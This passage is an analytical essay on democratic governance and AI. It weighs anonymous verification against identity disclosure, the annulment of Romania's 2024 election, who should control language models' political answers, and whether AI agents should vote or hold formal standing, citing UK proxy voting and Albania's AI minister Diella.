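Verifying users can conflict with protecting their anonymity. An anonymous whistleblower needs to hide her identity from the authorities, while her readers need to know that she is one person with one account. Credentials that prove this without revealing her name would meet both needs, but only if people trust the cryptography and the issuer, and someone who fears her own government may reasonably trust neither. A platform could reduce the harm by letting unverified accounts post while ranking verified ones higher, though unverified dissidents would then reach fewer people.

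Governments can also misuse the power to act against coordination. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election two days before the run-off, after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, later warned that courts should not base such a decision only on classified intelligence. Evidence that accounts worked together doesn't show how many votes they changed. Annulment also discards votes permanently, whereas a wrongly flagged campaigner can appeal and get her account back, so annulling an election should require far stronger proof than suspending accounts.

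Leaving these decisions to companies creates a different problem. A few firms decide what hundreds of millions of people hear when they ask about a candidate, and voters can't remove those firms' directors. Governments may also try to influence those decisions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", which gives companies a commercial reason to satisfy the administration's idea of neutrality. Open-weight models weaken both company and government control because anyone can run and inspect them, but propagandists can also run them without oversight. Independent audits with legal access to data seem the better compromise, because they can expose a slant without letting either the government or the auditor write the answers.

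### Should an AI representative have formal standing?

Formal standing would require an institution to count what an agent says or how it votes. A council can get much of the benefit of agents without giving them votes if it accepts comments that agents draft and citizens approve, and treats them like any other letter.

Britain lets a voter appoint another voter to cast a ballot in their place, but one person can do this for at most four others, of whom no more than two may live in the country. These limits stop anyone from collecting a large number of votes. A single model that voted for a million citizens would defeat that purpose, even if each citizen had written separate instructions. It would also need to know how each of them wanted to vote, which would threaten the secret ballot.

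A person would still have to be accountable for an agent's actions. When Albania named an AI system, Diella, its minister for public procurement in September 2025, the president's decree made the prime minister responsible for it. Voters can remove a prime minister, but if each citizen has an agent, the responsible person is presumably the citizen, who may never have checked what the agent did. Companies and clubs can experiment with agents that vote, but no trial has yet shown that agents represent people accurately enough for public elections.
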